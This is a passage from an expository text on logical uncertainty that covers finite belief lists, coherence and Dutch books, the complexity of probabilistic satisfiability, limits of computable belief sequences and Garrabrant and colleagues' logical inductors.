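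A default of 0 causes the most trouble when the reasoner conditions. The probability of φ given ψ is ℙ(φ ∧ ψ)/ℙ(ψ), so she needs a probability for the conjunction. On day 2, her list had "1+1=2" at 1 and "2047 is not prime" at 0.9, but it didn't have their conjunction. The conjunction therefore had probability 0, and conditioning on "2047 is not prime" would have lowered her probability for "1+1=2" from 1 to 0. To avoid this, she would have to list the conjunctions as well.

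Conditioning on an unlisted sentence is worse, because it requires dividing by 0. Garrabrant and colleagues stipulate that every sentence then gets a conditional probability of 1, on the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. The result has infinite support, so it is a pricing but no longer a belief state. A default of 1/2 would hardly help here, because an unlisted sentence and its unlisted conjunctions would all have probability 1/2, and the ratio would again be 1.

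The reasoner could also leave unlisted sentences without a probability, which would separate what she hasn't considered from what she disbelieves. But the betting strategies that Garrabrant and colleagues define may look up the price of any sentence on any day so far, so every sentence needs a price. A simpler remedy is to keep the list along with the function it defines. An entry of 0 would then record disbelief, and a missing entry would record that she had never considered the sentence. Giving unlisted sentences probability 0 is a convention, and it doesn't stop a reasoner with finite lists from meeting Garrabrant and colleagues' standard of good reasoning.

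### Beliefs that nobody has listed

People seem to believe far more than they have ever put into words. Someone who has never compared 4,381 with 9,002 will agree at once that the first is smaller, and it is natural to say that she believed it all along. The philosopher Gilbert Harman called such a belief implicit, because she can easily infer it from her explicit beliefs. A belief state includes it only if the sentence is on her list.

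The list can include beliefs the reasoner isn't currently thinking about. She kept Goldbach's conjecture at 0.9 while she was busy dividing 2047 by 11 and 13. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, meaning that she has it stored and would use it if needed. Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from mere dispositions to believe, where the person forms the belief only when the question comes up. The list leaves out these mere dispositions. This seems right for the eleven ones, since nobody had an opinion before counting, but it is less clear for 4,381 and 9,002, where the answer comes so quickly.

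She must also leave out some beliefs about her own beliefs. In 1962 Jaakko Hintikka proposed that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Garrabrant and colleagues wonder where this should stop. If she could list φ only by also listing "I believe φ", she would have to list "I believe that I believe φ" as well, and so on without end, which is impossible on a finite list. So every day she believes something without recording that she believes it.

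A harder problem for finite lists is that some infinite families of beliefs take almost no effort. Anyone who understands "or" will accept "1+1=2 or ψ" after reading the first few symbols, whatever ψ is. There are infinitely many such sentences, and a reasoner could judge any one of them correctly in a second. So having little time to think doesn't imply that she has only finitely many beliefs.

One can reply that a market can represent all of these implicit beliefs. A pricing may give probability 1 to every sentence that begins "1+1=2 or" and to every true comparison between two whole numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues prove their general results for markets, so those results still apply to anyone who uses a market to model implicit beliefs.

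But a market also allows a reasoner who knows every digit of π. To admit the easy answers and exclude the hard ones, we would have to put a time limit on each question and give the sentence probability 0 if the program hasn't answered by then. The result is still a pricing, but the reasoner's beliefs depend on the limit. She has no opinion about the eleven ones if the limit is one second, but if it is a minute, she believed all along that their sum was odd. Lopez-Wild describes a similar objection by the philosopher Jennifer Carr, who argues that theories of limited reasoners depend on settings such as speed and memory, and that no setting is the correct one. A finite list needs no time limit, because a sentence is either on it or not. Someone still has to decide how much the reasoner writes each day, because the definition doesn't specify it.

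## How does a belief state differ from a probability measure on a fixed algebra?

The reasoner's daily list of beliefs resembles a standard probability measure because both assign numbers between 0 and 1 to claims, but they differ in four ways.

| | Measure on a fixed algebra | Belief state |
|---|---|---|
| What has a probability | Events, so equivalent sentences share one number | Strings of symbols, so equivalent sentences may have different numbers |
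| Domain | Every event in the algebra | A finite list, with 0 for every other sentence |
| Values | Any real numbers from 0 to 1 | Fractions from 0 to 1 |
| Constraints | The whole set gets 1, and probabilities of disjoint events add | None |

### Strings and events

"φ or ψ" and "ψ or φ" are different strings, so a belief state may give the first a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.4. A measure must give them the same probability, because they are true in the same outcomes and are therefore the same event. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a bettor who compares the prices of φ and ¬¬φ on day 5, buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. With a measure, there would be no price difference to exploit, because φ and ¬¬φ are the same event.

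Logicians turn sentences into an algebra by grouping provably equivalent sentences into classes and treating each class as an event. In Peano arithmetic, all the theorems form one class, since any two theorems imply each other. "1+1=2" therefore belongs to the same event as the true claim about the 87,653rd digit of π. No program can decide in general whether two sentences belong to the same event, because that would require deciding which sentences are theorems.

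When the algebra is small, grouping sentences saves a lot of writing. Two sentences φ and ψ can be true or false in four combinations. Using "and", "or" and "not", we can build infinitely many sentences from them, but these name only 16 events, one for each set of combinations. Finger (2019) points out in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* that the values of a measure on the smallest events of a finite algebra fix all its other values. Here the smallest events are the four combinations, so four numbers that add up to 1 give a probability to infinitely many sentences, whereas a belief state with four entries gives a nonzero probability to at most four.

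A measure can also have irrational values. For example, a point chosen at random in a square lands inside the largest circle that fits in the square with probability π/4. In a belief state, the reasoner has to use a rational approximation such as 0.785.

Someone who chooses a measure on the small algebra picks the probabilities of the four combinations, and these determine the rest. The reasoner picks each number on her list separately. She may also change any of them the next day, while a measure normally changes by conditioning.

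### Every finite list leaves out a tautology

A *tautology* is a sentence that is true whatever the truth values of its parts, such as "φ or not φ". Every theory proves all the tautologies, so coherence requires each of them to have probability 1. There are infinitely many tautologies ("1=1 or not 1=1", "2=2 or not 2=2" and so on), but a belief state lists only finitely many sentences. It therefore omits some tautologies and gives them probability 0, so no belief state is coherent, whatever the theory.

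A longer list doesn't bring her closer in this respect. After she adds a million tautologies, infinitely many others still have probability 0 when they should have 1.

A pricing can avoid this problem because it may be nonzero on infinitely many sentences. For example, the coin-toss rule for unlisted sentences gives every tautology probability 1, and it is coherent relative to a theory with no axioms, whose only theorems are the tautologies. So finite support alone makes every belief state incoherent, even when the theory contains no arithmetic.

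### Coherence on the listed sentences

The probabilities in a list can still be coherent if we ignore the zeros for unlisted sentences. They are coherent if they could have come from a measure. This means we can assign a probability to each combination of truth values so that, for every listed sentence, the probabilities of the combinations that make it true add up to its listed probability.

Suppose the reasoner gives φ probability 0.6, ψ probability 0.7 and "φ and ψ" probability 0.2. No probability distribution matches these values, because "φ or ψ" would then have probability 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.1. Given the first two values, the conjunction must have probability at least 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3.

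A bookie can buy a $1 ticket on the conjunction from the reasoner for 20 cents and sell her $1 tickets on φ and ψ for 60 and 70 cents. He takes in $1.10 more than he spends before settling the tickets.

| Which are true | Bookie pays | Bookie collects | Bookie's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $2 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Only φ | $1 | $0 | $0.10 |
| Only ψ | $1 | $0 | $0.10 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $1.10 |

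The bookie gains at least 10 cents in every case. Like the weather bookie, he needs no opinion about which sentences are true, and he only has to know what "and" means. The bookie who has computed a digit of π can't make a Dutch book of this kind, because a list containing only the sentence about that digit, at 1/10, passes the test.

De Finetti proved that the two ways of finding fault with a list always agree. In Finger's version of the theorem, some distribution matches the list if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. One direction follows from averaging. If a distribution matches the list, any bet at the listed prices has an average gain of 0 under that distribution, so the bookie can't gain in every combination.

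Geometry shows why a bookie can always win against a reasoner whose probabilities match no distribution. Treat the probabilities of φ, ψ and "φ and ψ" as the coordinates x, y and z of a point in a cube. The four possible combinations of truth values are the corners (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,1). Each distribution gives a weighted average of these corners, and the averages fill a tetrahedron that takes up one sixth of the cube. Every point in the tetrahedron satisfies x + y − z ≤ 1, with equality on one face. The reasoner's point (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) lies outside because x + y − z = 1.1. The coefficients 1, 1 and −1 also give the bookie's winning bets, which are to sell φ, sell ψ and buy the conjunction. His guaranteed gain is the excess of 0.1. For longer lists of sentences the solid has more dimensions, but a flat surface still separates it from any point outside, and the coefficients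 of that surface again give the winning bets.

A reasoner can't find every conflict in her list of probabilities by comparing two or three entries at a time. In one of Finger's examples, a doctor supposes that a disease appears only in people who have at least two of three genes, but each gene appears in just 60 per cent of patients. The doctor's list has six entries. Three give each gene probability 0.6, and three give probability 1 to the claim that a patient has at least one gene of a given pair. The list is incoherent because the pair entries require patients to have at least two of the genes on average, while the single-gene entries make the average three times 0.6, or 1.8. Yet if the doctor removes any one entry, some probability distribution matches the other five.

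### What a truth table leaves out

This test depends only on how sentences are built from "and", "or" and "not". Suppose the reasoner gives probability 1/2 to each of the ten sentences about the 87,653rd digit of π. None of the ten contains any of these words, so the test allows all 1,024 combinations of truth values, including those in which the digit is both a 3 and a 7, and her list passes.

She can improve the test by adding theorems she has already proved, each with probability 1, and running it again. If she adds theorems that no two of the ten are both true, the list fails the test because the ten probabilities add up to 5. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a reasoner can check truth values for a finite set of sentences against a finite set of theorems, "but that's about it".

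No program can decide, for every list, whether it is coherent relative to Peano arithmetic. Assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent, a list whose only entry gives φ probability 1 is coherent relative to it exactly when Peano arithmetic doesn't refute φ, and no program can decide this for every φ. But if a list conflicts with the theorems, finitely many of them are enough to show it. A program can therefore find any conflict eventually by proving more and more theorems and testing the list against those proved so far. If there is no conflict, the program runs for ever.

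### How long does the test take?

Computer scientists call the test *probabilistic satisfiability*. George Boole posed the problem in 1854, and according to Finger others have since rediscovered it several times.

The obvious way to check whether a list of probabilities is coherent is to write out every combination of truth values, but 50 basic sentences have 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a thousand trillion. If the list is coherent, far fewer combinations are enough to show it. In 1988 Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved that if any distribution matches the probabilities assigned to k sentences, then so does one that uses at most k + 1 combinations. A list of 20 sentences therefore needs at most 21, however many basic sentences it involves. Anyone given these combinations and their probabilities can confirm the match by simple arithmetic.

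Finding them is the hard part. Probabilistic satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It is also at least as hard as any other problem in NP, because when every listed probability is 1, it asks whether any combination makes all the listed sentences true, and a fast method for answering that would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Problems with both properties are called *NP-complete*, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them.

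Probabilities make even some easy cases hard. Suppose every listed sentence has the form "A or B", where A and B are each a basic sentence or the negation of one. If all the probabilities are 1, the problem can be solved quickly. *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments* reports that it is NP-hard when other probabilities are allowed. Practical programs avoid writing out the whole table. Finger describes one that starts with k + 1 combinations and repeatedly searches for another that would bring the totals closer to a match.

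The program that computes a belief sequence has no time limit for each day's list, so it could run the test every day and correct the list before printing it. A computable belief sequence can therefore be coherent on its listed sentences every day. However, the test doesn't determine which number to correct. The reasoner could make her list coherent by raising the number for the conjunction from 0.2 to 0.3 or by lowering the number for φ from 0.6 to 0.5.

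### No program can sort theorems from refutable sentences

A pricing can give every tautology probability 1, but no pricing can be coherent relative to Peano arithmetic. We could ask for much less, requiring only that every theorem of Peano arithmetic has a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. The sentences that Peano arithmetic leaves open could have any probability, and the probabilities wouldn't have to be additive. A pricing that gave every theorem 0.51 and every refutable sentence 0.49 would meet this requirement.

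No pricing passes, as the program q used to rule out coherent pricings shows. The program outputs 1 if the pricing gives the sentence "q outputs 1" a probability below 1/2, and outputs something else otherwise. The sentence is therefore either a theorem with a probability below 1/2 or refutable with a probability of at least 1/2. This argument does not use the addition law.

So no program can sort all sentences into two sets, with every theorem in the first and every refutable sentence in the second. If one could, a pricing that gave probability 1 to the first set and 0 to the second would pass.

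Logicians call two sets *computably inseparable* when no program can sort them in this way. Cheng (2022), in *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics*, explains that the theorems and refutable sentences of Peano arithmetic have a stronger property. Suppose two programs list disjoint sets, one containing all the theorems and the other all the refutable sentences. A single program can take any such pair of programs and produce a sentence in neither set.

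Adapting an example from Garrabrant and colleagues shows how large a pricing's mistake must be. Let χ be a sentence that, like "q outputs 1", is true exactly when its own price is less than 50 cents. Peano arithmetic can prove what the price is, because a program computes it. If χ costs 30 cents, it is a theorem and its price is 70 cents too low. If it costs 80 cents, it is refutable and its price is 80 cents too high. The error is smallest when χ costs exactly 50 cents, but χ is then refutable and its price is still 50 cents too high. Every pricing therefore misprices some provable or refutable sentence by at least 50 cents.

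### What the argument assumes

The theory must prove the output of any program that halts and refute every other output. Theories much weaker than Peano arithmetic can do this. *Pour-El's Landscape* (2023) attributes the same result to Raymond Smullyan's work for a theory called R, which settles sums and products of particular numbers but has no principle of induction. The theory should also be consistent, but only to keep the claim from being trivial, since an inconsistent theory proves and refutes every sentence.

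The argument also relies on the prices being fractions. Suppose we allowed computable real numbers and gave φ the price 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ if its shortest proof has k characters, 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ if its shortest refutation has k characters, and exactly 1/2 if it has neither. A program can approximate this price to within 2⁻ⁿ by checking all proofs of up to n characters. Every theorem then has a price above 1/2 and every refutable sentence has a price below 1/2, as required. The argument fails for these prices because q might never finish comparing a price with 1/2.

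These prices are of little use, since a theorem whose shortest proof has a thousand characters has almost exactly the same price as an open question. If we require theorems to have prices above 2/3 and refutable sentences to have prices below 1/3, a rough approximation of each price is enough to tell the two apart, so the argument also works when prices are computable real numbers.

A theory is undecidable if no program can tell which sentences are its theorems, and *essentially undecidable* if every consistent theory extending it is undecidable as well. Essential undecidability rules out coherent pricings, but undecidability alone does not. Given a coherent pricing, a program could go through the sentences in order, accepting each one if its conjunction with everything accepted so far has a probability above 0, and otherwise accepting its negation. The accepted sentences would form a consistent,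 decidable theory that extends the original one.

But essential undecidability doesn't rule out a pricing that only has to give theorems probabilities above 1/2 and refutable sentences probabilities below 1/2, because the sentences above 1/2 need not form a consistent theory. For instance, the ten sentences from "the digit is not 0" to "the digit is not 9" could each have probability 0.9, though they can't all be true. *Essential Hereditary Undecidability* (2022) cites Andrzej Ehrenfeucht's example of an essentially undecidable theory whose theorems a program can separate from its refutable sentences. A pricing could give all the theorems of that theory probability 1 and all its refutable sentences probability 0. It would be incoherent only because it breaks the addition law.

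### From a single pricing to a sequence

Hilary Putnam wanted a logic of scientific reasoning to have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that are in some sense accessible. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study how these two aims conflict. They begin with a 1982 framework by Gaifman and Snir that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, provable or not. If an arithmetical formula could define such probabilities, another could pick out the truths of arithmetic, since they would be exactly the arithmetical sentences with probability 1. Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula can do that, so the probabilities are not definable in arithmetic and therefore not computable. Mercier and colleagues then require certainty only about what is provable. An arithmetical formula can then define suitable probabilities, but no algorithm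 can compute them.

A computable belief sequence uses a rich language and is generated by a program, but its beliefs need not be coherent on any particular day. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) describe a coherent distribution as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach by thinking forever. No program can compute such a distribution, so they study programs that compute successive approximations to it.

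A series can correct mistakes that no single pricing can avoid. Let χ₅ be a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day 5 is less than 50 cents. Whatever price the reasoner sets that day, it is wrong by at least 50 cents. If she leaves χ₅ off her list, for example, its price is 0 even though it is a theorem. On day 6 she can look up the old price and give χ₅ its correct value, although χ₆, the corresponding sentence for day 6, is now mispriced.

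The proof lister eventually corrects every such mistake, so her probabilities converge to 1 for every theorem and to 0 for every refutable sentence. A single program prints all of her daily lists, but no program can compute the limits, because they separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. The same is true of any computable belief sequence whose probabilities converge in this way.

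## How do the beliefs change, and what can they converge to?

The proof lister ends up with the right probability for every theorem by writing a new list each day, although no program could compute all her final answers in advance. This way of changing one's mind is much freer than the one Bayesians usually recommend.

### Conditioning and rewriting

Lopez-Wild states two norms that most Bayesians accept. First, a reasoner's beliefs should form a probability function over an algebra of events. Second, when she learns that event A has happened, her new probability for any event B should be her old probability for B given A. Her present beliefs therefore determine how she will respond to anything she might learn.

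Conditioning can't represent learning a theorem, because a coherent reasoner already gives every theorem probability 1. If her theory could prove Fermat's Last Theorem, the publication of Andrew Wiles's proof in 1995 would not have changed any of her probabilities.

In a computable belief sequence, the reasoner writes the next day's list of probabilities however she likes. She may use Bayes' theorem to choose them, as she did on day 3 after her first divisions, but she doesn't have to. The disadvantage is that coherent beliefs may not stay coherent. They always do if she conditions on an event of positive probability, but if she rewrites her list freely, she may raise the probability of "1+1≠2" to 1 overnight.

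Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (2013) describes a mathematician whose beliefs change in two ways. She has a finite memory and holds beliefs only about a limited stock of sentences. She must give two equivalent sentences the same probability only if her stock contains every sentence of a proof that they are equivalent. When she adopts a new axiom, she conditions on it. She can't add a sentence to the stock by conditioning, because she has no earlier probability for it. The new sentence may also complete a proof that φ and ψ are equivalent. If she had given φ a probability of 0.3 and ψ a probability of 0.6, she must then change at least one of them, even though she has accepted no new axiom. Hahn wanted the probabilities to approach a coherent limit as the stock grows to include the whole language, whatever order the mathematician adds the sentences in.

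### A growing database of theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database. They model the database as a *deductive process*, a computable sequence D₁, D₂, D₃, … of finite sets of sentences, each containing the one before. We can read Dₙ as the theorems the community has proved by the end of day n.

In their standard example, Dₙ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters. A program can compute Dₙ by checking every string of up to n characters, as the proof lister does. This takes a long time, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives nearly 10¹⁷ strings of exactly ten characters.

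The database doesn't have to contain every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues call a deductive process complete for a theory Γ if the sentences that eventually appear in it rule out exactly the worlds that Γ rules out. They test worlds with truth tables, so the process can omit any theorem that follows from listed ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". But it must include theorems that capture the rules for "every" and "some". For example, it needs theorems that link "for every x, x+0=x" to "1+0=1", because a truth table treats each sentence as a single unit with no connection to the other.

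Although a deductive process never withdraws a theorem, a reasoner's probabilities can fall as well as rise. The process is computable, so the program that writes her lists can run it and still needs no outside information.

### Why a number changes

The reasoner may change a probability because of a new theorem. On day 5 she found that 23 × 89 = 2047, and lowered the probability of "2047 is prime" to 0. A theorem can also change a probability without settling the question, as when Zhang's bound on the gaps between primes made the twin prime conjecture seem more likely.

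She may also have started to consider a new sentence. Her belief in "2047 is not prime" went from 0 to 0.9 on day 2 because she thought about it for the first time, although she hadn't proved anything overnight.

Or she may have had more time. On day 4 she ran out of time before raising "2047 is prime" from 0.6 to 0.7. Another ten minutes would have changed that probability without any new theorem or sentence. In the belief sequence that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, the reasoner has more computing power each day.

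The spreadsheet shows the new number but not which of these caused the change.

### Do the numbers settle down?

A row of the spreadsheet converges to a value v if, for any margin, however small, there is a day after which every entry in the row is within that margin of v. If every row converges, the belief sequence *converges pointwise*, and the function that gives each sentence the value its row converges to is the limit valuation, written ℙ∞. "Pointwise" means that rows may converge at different speeds. The proof lister's rows all converge, but on every day infinitely many theorems still have probability 0, so there is no day by which all the rows have settled.

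A computable belief sequence need not converge, as the reasoner who alternates between 0 and 1 shows. She is obviously foolish, but a careful reasoner can have the same problem. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a reasoner who conditions on proofs can have her probabilities made to rise and fall forever.

Suppose she gives A probability 1/2. A colleague proves that A implies B, a claim she considers independent of A and also gives probability 1/2. The four combinations of truth values each had probability 1/4, and the proof rules out the one in which A is true and B is false. A is true in one of the remaining three, so its probability falls to 1/3. He then proves that A implies two more claims of this kind, and the probability falls to 1/5 and then 1/9, because each proof halves the odds on A. Next he proves that other claims of this kind imply A. Each of these proofs rules out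 half of the remaining probability that A is false, which doubles the odds on A, so six of them raise its probability from 1/9 to 8/9. He then goes back to proving that A implies new claims, and its probability falls again.

The colleague never lies. To lower the reasoner's confidence in A, he tells her that A implies B, where B is a theorem she doesn't recognise. This is true whatever A is, because B is a theorem. To raise her confidence in A, he tells her that a refutable claim implies A, which is also true because refutable claims imply everything. He can keep doing this because no program can separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, so there are always some theorems to which she gives a probability of at most 1/2. True implications can also change someone's confidence without a malicious colleague. For example, the axiom of choice in set theory implies the Banach–Tarski paradox,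 that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Learning this may reasonably lower someone's confidence in the axiom.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's way to condition on proofs without this problem. A random process draws sentences, giving each a fixed positive chance, and redraws whenever a sentence contradicts the earlier ones by truth table. The probability of φ is the chance that it appears somewhere in the sequence. The reasoner treats the theorems people show her as the sentences drawn so far. As long as φ is consistent with them, it has at least its fixed chance of being drawn next, so a colleague can't push its probability towards 0. These beliefs converge to a coherent distribution.

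### Which limits are possible?

A belief sequence can converge to values that no program can compute. For example, suppose a reasoner considers one more Diophantine equation each day, which is a polynomial equation for which we want whole-number solutions. At first she gives probability 1 to "this equation has no solutions". She keeps trying more candidate numbers on every equation she has considered, and if she finds a solution to one, she lowers its probability to 0 and keeps it there.

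She changes her mind at most once about each equation, and her final belief is always right, but no program can list exactly the equations without solutions. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) uses the set of these equations as its typical example of a set that a program can settle only in the limit. It also extends both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to formal systems whose theorems are determined in this way, so letting a system retract mistakes doesn't remove incompleteness.

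We can describe all the possible limits using a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever halts. A valuation is the limit of some computable belief sequence exactly when a program with access to the oracle could approximate the valuation's value for any sentence to any desired precision.

Suppose first that a computable belief sequence converges, and that we want to find the limit for φ to within 1/100. For each day N in turn, we write a program that searches for two days, on or after day N, on which the probabilities of φ differ by more than 1/100. We use the oracle to check whether the search ever halts. Because the probabilities of φ converge, for some N the search never halts. From that day on, no two probabilities of φ differ by more than 1/100, so the probability on day N is within 1/100 of the limit.

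For the converse, suppose a program M can approximate a valuation V with the help of the oracle. The reasoner has no oracle, so she guesses its answers. On day n, she guesses that a program halts if it does so within n steps, and that it never halts otherwise. She then runs M for n steps using these guesses. Many will be wrong at first, but M needs only finitely many of the oracle's answers to approximate V(φ) to any given accuracy, and her guess for each one is eventually right and stays right. After enough days, she gets the same result that M would have given with the oracle.

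She still needs to choose one number to write down, without knowing which of her answers are already right. On day n she runs M for accuracies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/2ⁿ. Each answer gives an interval that should contain V(φ). She starts with the range from 0 to 1 and narrows it to its overlap with each interval in turn, stopping at the first interval that doesn't overlap it or hasn't been computed. She then writes down the midpoint of the remaining range. Once the first ten answers are right, their intervals all contain V(φ), so she uses at least those ten. Her number is then within 1/512 of V(φ), and it gets closer as more answers become right. If she does this for the first n sentences on day n, her lists are finite and form a computable belief sequence that converges to V.

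Logicians call this result the limit lemma and usually credit it to Joseph Shoenfield, who published it in 1959. In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam each studied programs that may revise their answers as long as the revisions eventually stop. Their work was a forerunner of this way of modelling belief. Putnam called the predicates that such programs can decide "trial and error predicates".

The oracle can't determine the truth of every sentence of arithmetic, so no computable belief sequence converges to the whole truth about arithmetic. In *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) use the same boundary to classify idealised methods of learning. They prove that AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns from rewards, lies beyond this boundary. They conclude that no finite computation can approximate AIXI, although computations can approximate other agents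 that are almost as good.

### What finite lists do to the limits

Restricting each day's beliefs to a finite list doesn't exclude any limits. Given any market that converges, we can keep its prices for the first n sentences on day n and set all the others to 0. From day k onwards, the kth sentence has the same price as in the original market, so it converges to the same value.

The cut can change the diagonal drastically, though. Let φₙ again be "1+1+…+1 is even" with 2n ones, and suppose a market gives each φₙ probability 1 on day n. φₙ comes far below row n in the spreadsheet because so many shorter strings are sentences, so the cut sets its probability to 0 on day n. A reasoner who had spotted the pattern then appears to have missed it every time. She can avoid this by keeping all sentences of up to 20n characters rather than the first n rows, which is still a finite list.

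We can learn very little from the limits about beliefs on any particular day, because we could replace the first million columns with nonsense without changing the limit valuation. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues make this criticism of algorithms whose only merit is a coherent limit. For example, a reasoner might give probability 1 to both "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1" and correct herself only when prg finishes running. If she does this for every program that halts, she will always be making such mistakes about programs that are still running.

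### When is a belief final?

A *logical inductor* is a market that no betting strategy computable in polynomial time can exploit. Its prices, read as probabilities, always converge, and for theorems they converge to 1. However, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is no rule for how long the reasoner must wait before trusting a probability.

Proposition 5.5.1 of *Logical Induction* states that no program can compute a function f that takes any sentence φ and margin ε and returns a day after which φ's probability stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. For sentences that aren't theorems, f may return any day. The result applies to theories that can represent computable functions, such as Peano arithmetic.

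To prove this, suppose a program could compute f. Given any φ, we could then run two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and one for a failure of the bound, meaning a whole number b and a day n after f(φ, 1/b) on which the probability of φ is 1 − 1/b or lower.

If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds, and the second search never does because the bound holds. If φ is not a theorem, the search for a proof never succeeds, but the second search does, because a logical inductor's probability for an unprovable sentence converges to a value below 1. Suppose this value is 0.93. With b = 20, the bound would require the probability to stay above 0.95, but on all sufficiently late days it is below that. Exactly one search succeeds in each case, so we learn whether φ is a theorem. No program can decide this for every sentence, so no program can compute f.

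The argument uses only the fact that the limit is 1 for theorems and less than 1 for everything else, so it also applies to the proof lister, for whom f would give a computable upper bound on the length of a theorem's shortest proof. Working faster doesn't help, because a reasoner who did 10ⁿ days' work on day n would have a new computable sequence with the same limits, and the argument would apply to that sequence too. Garrabrant and colleagues expect some trade-off between the time a logical inductor spends on each day's prices and the number of days it needs to converge, but they leave open what it is.

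Suppose the reasoner has given φ a probability of 0.6 for a thousand days and wonders whether this is her final view. She will eventually see any later move of more than 0.01, but if there is none, waiting will never confirm it, because a search for one would run for ever. The halting oracle could tell her whether that search would ever end. She doesn't need the oracle in some cases, such as the 87,653rd digit of π, where she can work out how long the calculation takes and plan to write down the answer on that day. The proposition excludes only a rule that works for all theorems.

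### Can examples make her certain?

Goldbach's conjecture is about every even number above 2, and a program can check it for any one of them. Logicians call a sentence Π₁ if it has the form "for every x, ψ(x)" and a program can check ψ(x) for each x. In 1964 Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's belief in a generalisation should approach certainty as the examples she has seen approach all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *Gaifman inductivity* and state it for Π₁ sentences.

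A coherent reasoner can be certain of every example of a generalisation without being certain of the generalisation itself. A generalisation implies any finite number of its examples, so it can't be more probable than their conjunction, but it may be less probable. Peano arithmetic has models that contain extra numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a coherent reasoner can suspect that one of these is a counterexample. She may therefore give probability 1 to every example of Goldbach's conjecture but only 0.9 to the conjecture. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) discusses a condition of Gaifman's that rules this out by requiring the probability of a generalisation to equal the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer conjunctions of its examples.

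We ask too much if we require every generalisation to get probability 1 whenever all its examples do. Every example of a true Π₁ sentence is a theorem, so the sentence gets probability 1. A true sentence of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, R(x,y)", where a program can check R, follows from a true Π₁ sentence about one particular x, so it also gets probability 1. The same then holds for a true generalisation whose examples all have that form, and so on through any number of quantifiers. The limit valuation would therefore give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, and no computable belief sequence converges to such a valuation.

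One could require only that the reasoner become certain of the true Π₁ sentences, as the equation solver does for her equations. Sawin and Demski studied this weaker requirement in 2013. According to the abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *New report* (2014), a reasoner who converges to probability 1 on true Π₁ sentences and has "some plausible coherence properties" must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ sentences. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x,y)", where a program can check R. A commenter beneath *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff* quotes a stronger version in which some true Π₂ sentence gets probability 0.

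The stronger version follows from a few assumptions. The belief sequence is computable and converges, and every true Π₁ sentence has limit 1. In the limit, "there is an x such that ψ(x)" is at least as probable as ψ(k) for any particular k, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to at most 1. Let ρ be a sentence that is true exactly when, for every k and every day m, there is a later day on which ρ has a probability below 1/k. ρ is a Π₂ sentence, and Peano arithmetic can express it because a program computes the probabilities.

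Suppose ρ is false. Then there are numbers k and m such that the probability of ρ is at least 1/k on every day after m. This is a true Π₁ sentence, since each day can be checked separately, so its probability converges to 1. It implies the negation of ρ, whose probability therefore also converges to 1, so the probability of ρ must converge to 0. This contradicts the fact that the probability of ρ stays at or above 1/k after day m.

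So ρ is true, and its probability comes as close to 0 as we like on infinitely many days. Since the probability converges, its limit is 0. Trying to become certain of every true generalisation has therefore made the reasoner certain, in the limit, that ρ is false.

Garrabrant and colleagues summarise Sawin and Demski's theorem as showing that no beliefs can be computably approximable, Gaifman inductive, non-dogmatic and weakly coherent all at once. The requirement that ρ violates is being non-dogmatic, which means never settling at 0 or 1 without a proof or disproof.

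With full coherence, the conflict arises even without non-dogmatism. By the limit lemma, a program with the halting oracle could approximate the limit valuation. We could then repeat the argument about the program q, which does the opposite of what the valuation predicts, but let q use the oracle. Whenever the oracle answers that a program never halts, that answer is a true Π₁ sentence and has probability 1. Together with the theorems of Peano arithmetic, these answers determine q's output, so the limit valuation would have to predict it correctly. This is impossible because q does the opposite of whatever the valuation predicts.

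A logical inductor is coherent in the limit and non-dogmatic, so it can't be Gaifman inductive. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it proves every case of the generalisation "no string is a proof of 0=1 in Peano arithmetic" but not the generalisation itself. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic therefore converges to 1 on each case and to less than 1 on the generalisation. The same would happen with Goldbach's conjecture if it were true but unprovable, however many even numbers the reasoner checked. Staying uncertain of a true generalisation seems less bad than being certain of a falsehood like the negation of ρ, since mathematicians who have checked a billion cases of a conjecture still want a proof.

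## Can a reasonable belief sequence be computed?

Garrabrant and colleagues count a belief sequence as reasonable if it is a logical inductor, which means that no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. A trader is a betting strategy that buys and sells shares in sentences at the reasoner's prices. It is polynomial-time if a program can work out its trades for day n in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with n. It exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, counting on each day every world that the theorems proved so far don't rule out.

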